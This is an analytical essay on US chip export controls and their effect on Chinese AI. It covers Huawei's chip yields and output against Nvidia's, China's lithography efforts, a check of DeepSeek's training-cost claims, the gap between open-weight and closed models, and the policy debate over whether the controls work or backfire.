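- 400 mm² die: e^(−4.00 × 0.2) = e^(−0.80), or about 45%

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get nearly three times as many good ones. But each would have 40% less area for circuits, making the chip weaker. McGuire points out that the 950 has less total processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C, and reads this as a sign that Chinese plants are struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

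### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that the controls should stay. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. For Nvidia he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025, growing 50% a year. For Huawei he took the high end of public estimates, 400,000 in 2025, rising to 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, then doubled all three to make an aggressive case. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

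The result doesn't depend much on which estimate of Huawei's production is used. Epoch AI later put 2025 production at 800,000 chips, the same as McGuire's aggressive figure. For 2026, it estimates 1.5 million Ascends against 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, that is 880,000 against 23 million. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, with an upper bound of about 6%. Both studies compare performance on paper, which probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are because its software is less mature. They also leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, so they understate China's total.

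Processor dies may not be the tightest limit on Huawei's accelerator production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies, and at a 45% yield about 64 would work, so SMIC would need fewer than 3,000 wafers a month, before packaging losses. At the same defect rate, the 60 million phones that analysts once expected Huawei to sell in 2024 would take about 15,000 wafers a month. These rough numbers suggest that SMIC's customers could be short of wafers even though Huawei's accelerators use few of them.

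High-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in December 2024, is the scarcer part. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. Chinese-made memory is enough for only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips. Half the total, 750,000 chips, use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis missed this obstacle in 2023. It calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could yield over 10 million H100-sized dies a year, and noted that no equipment for making the memory was restricted.

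Huawei's roadmap has performance doubling with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 and then the 970 in 2028. SMIC's process will improve too little to deliver that, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package, and both reduce yields. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits two years earlier and thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, though it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

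McGuire wrote that Huawei would have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. But in September 2026 Huawei said a version of that chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). An earlier launch narrows the performance gap for a while, but Huawei would still need the memory to make the chip in large numbers.

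### China's own lithography machines

In November 2024 Zeihan said China lacked the ability "to produce or maintain" either DUV or EUV machines. His claim about maintenance went too far. Chip Briefing's *China's secret EUV machine* reports that Chinese plants have upgraded their older ASML DUV machines with second-hand wafer stages, lenses and sensors, which has helped them make more AI chips. TechSpot's *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* called the effect on yields marginal, but a plant that can fit a new stage and keep layers aligned to within a few nanometres can do a good deal of its own maintenance.

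Zeihan was mostly right that China couldn't build the machines. Reframed's *China's secret EUV machine isn't just a prototype* reports that SMIC has been testing DUV machines from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng, but testing them is a long way from running a production line on them.

EUV is harder still, but China has made more progress on it than most analysts expected. In December 2025, Potkin of Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The main problem is the optics, because Chinese institutes have struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The team has also relied on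 parts salvaged from old ASML machines and on restricted components from Nikon and Canon, which may be hard to obtain for more than a few machines.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date is for mass production. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines didn't reach the market until 2019. China will probably take less time because it can copy a machine that already works, with help from people who know it well. But a commercial machine also has to print wafers quickly and run reliably, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

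In 2023 Zeihan wrote that China could obtain EUV technology only through "subsidies, poaching, and theft", and gave this as a reason not to take Huawei's phone too seriously. The Shenzhen project has used generous state funding, recruits from ASML and reverse engineering, much as he described. He was wrong to assume that those methods wouldn't get China very far.

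## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1 that anyone could download. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had already said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

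Zeihan responded in a video that DeepSeek's low-cost model was "probably completely fabricated", arguing that almost anything that comes out of China involves some fraud. If the claim was true, he said, the Chinese would be "utterly unable to participate" in the breakthrough because they couldn't get the chips. He added that since DeepSeek had published its methods, others could try to repeat the work and would know in "weeks to months, not years" whether the claim was true.

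### Checking DeepSeek's claim

DeepSeek reported in its V3 technical report that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the machines. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers costing about $1.6 billion. In a later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

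Anyone can check whether the GPU-hours are plausible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for this stage, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of the H800's maximum on 16-bit numbers, an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text. Nearly all of that difference comes from V3's design, which uses only some of the model's parameters on each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many as V3 uses.

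Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic and supports the controls, had good reason to expose a fraud, but he wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was about what he would expect from the normal fall in training costs. He added that Anthropic had trained a comparable model for a few tens of millions of dollars. The saving was real but much smaller than the twentyfold one Zeihan described. DeepSeek's claim that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper than o1 referred to the price of using the models, not the cost of training them.

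Other researchers repeated the most surprising part of DeepSeek's work about as quickly as Zeihan predicted. He said DeepSeek claimed to have skipped teaching its model basic maths and "set them loose on calculus", but V3 had already learned the basics from its 14.8 trillion tokens. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped a later step, in which a model studies worked solutions, and instead rewarded the model for correct answers. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle for about $30. In March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the method to a mid-sized model and scored 50% on the same contest. DeepSeek had scored 47% with that model, using twice as many training steps.

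These reproductions confirm the method but not the cost of V3, because DeepSeek released its model and papers without the training data. Still, the arithmetic and Amodei's account make it very unlikely that DeepSeek made up the figure.

Zeihan also made mistakes about DeepSeek's H800 chips. He said Nvidia had designed them with DeepSeek, but they were a standard product for the whole Chinese market. He said the Biden administration had banned them "a couple months ago", but the ban dated from October 2023, as the written summary above his transcript correctly implies. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before then, and Nvidia says it did. China had not lost access to every downgraded chip either, since Nvidia could still sell it the H20.

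He also said that China's best chips were at about 14 nm, "a dozen generations" behind, and that even its 7 nm chips were half a dozen generations short of what AI needs. There are four generations from 14 nm to 3 nm (10, 7, 5 and 3). Nvidia's A100, on which many American companies trained their models, is a 7 nm chip.

### How close Chinese models have come

Zeihan's prediction that China couldn't take part has held up less well than his test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

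On the day Moonshot released the model's weights, the gap was 64 days, compared with 130 for R1 in January 2025. Kimi had been available to customers online for 12 days by then, so the gap was arguably 52 days. At that point, a different index from the same evaluator, cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), put Kimi ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Still, in an offline trial described by Bogaart, Mantell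 and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

Both measures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, their lead is longer than the figures show. Chinese companies could also have stronger unreleased models, but they have fewer chips for training models they don't sell.

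Benchmarks can also miss how useful a model is. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits the models of its period, so a single set can't measure the gap over several years. It also argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. That suggests the gap in useful work has narrowed as well.

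*America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. For released models, the lead is probably three to nine months, depending on the task.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. New capacity worldwide has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so China has roughly what the US had two years ago. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The centre is one of the largest in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing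 power.

### How China kept up with fewer chips

DeepSeek's parent had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. Larger companies stocked up while Nvidia was selling chips that fell below the thresholds. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The October 2023 rules came before Nvidia could deliver all the chips.

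SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China in 2024, worth about $12 billion, and Nvidia reported another $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when Washington stopped them. But a million H20s have only about as much processing power as 150,000 H100s.

Smuggled chips probably supplied more processing power for training than H20s did. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that roughly 750,000 chips were diverted. If most are at least as good as an H100, together they have about five times the processing power of a million H20s. But estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

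Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials investigated for providing American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Licensed sales of H200-family chips began late and soon stopped.

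There is no reliable separate total for rented chips, but Rhodium's forecasts can be used to make a rough estimate of how much compute comes from rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s combined. Rhodium expects the US to have six times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, or 12 times as much if Washington blocked smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming the American total stayed the same, those three routes would account for about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

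Zeihan was right that China would still depend on foreign chips, but the grey market he predicted was only part of the supply. Chinese companies bought many of their accelerators legally and used others without importing them.

Efficient methods let DeepSeek do more with its supply of chips. Besides using a small part of the model for each token, it did much of its training in 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. It also had to work around the H800's slow links, so it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. That left 15% of the chip doing no training arithmetic. Some of those units would have been needed for communication on an H100 too, but the example shows how a limit on link speed can reduce the computing power available for training.

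Chinese companies have also trained their models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that the mid-sized model scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest when trained on R1's answers, compared with 47% when it learned through trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges isn't a measure of how much their models improved. But if distillation matters as much as DeepSeek's experiment suggests, some of China's progress depends on American companies building better models first.

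### Did the controls work, buy time or backfire?

Supporters of the controls judge them mainly by computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the US Senate in June 2026 that Chinese chips were falling further behind, in large part because of the controls. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He thinks this matters because companies with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Anthropic wants tighter limits on both compute and distillation, and argues that the US has only a short time to secure its lead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such limits, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agrees that chips are the constraint. He said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, only the ban on advanced chips.

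In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report, Charles Wessner (2026) says he thinks controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and pair them with sustained investment in American innovation. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is more hostile to the controls, says the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it. It adds that how widely a country uses a technology matters most, and that a few months' lead at the frontier doesn't decide this.

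Others think the controls have made China stronger. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Imran Khalid (2026) points to Chinese chip-equipment makers, which have matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago, and to new Huawei plants meant to produce 7 nm chips in volume. Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips.

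The backfire argument has some support, because the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that Sheehan said they lacked. But Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls, and in 2026 it discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them. Self-reliance is therefore Chinese policy whether or not the US sells, although the controls have surely made Beijing more determined.

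Rhodium forecasts the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under two US policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chipmaking. These forecasts show how badly the controls would have to backfire.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to American compute | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

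Strict controls leave the US further ahead at either rate of growth, unless the controls themselves cause Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly instead of slowly. In that case the ratio in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, so the controls would have made no difference by that year, though the US would have had a much larger lead in the meantime. On these numbers, the controls would leave the US worse off only if they sped up Chinese chipmaking by more than Rhodium's range allows, or if they backfired after 2030.

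It is harder to say how much compute China would have had without the controls. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that both the controls and a shortage of capital were holding Chinese AI companies back, especially start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China would therefore probably have trailed the US even without the controls. But companies plan smaller budgets when they can't buy the best chips, so the controls caused part of the spending gap.

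The controls have probably denied China a large part of the AI compute it would otherwise have had. According to Nvidia's accounts, China and a few other affected countries provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rules. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI compute instead of a tenth, and the US had lost the difference, the American advantage would be about three to one instead of seven to one. This comparison is rough, and stockpiling inflated the earlier sales, so the true effect may be smaller.

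The effect on China's models has been much smaller so far, and analysts disagree about whether that will last. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that compute will matter more as AI systems take over research, because a country with nine times as much can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Brookings notes a related disagreement over how close superintelligence is. If it is near, a delay of even a few months could be decisive. If progress levels off, China has time to catch up, and the sales American companies gave up matter more.

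A better test began in November 2026. That month, according to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If they succeed and Chinese models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, compute will look like much less of a bottleneck than Feith and Anthropic believe. A gap of a year or more would suggest that China had kept up largely by getting around the earlier controls.
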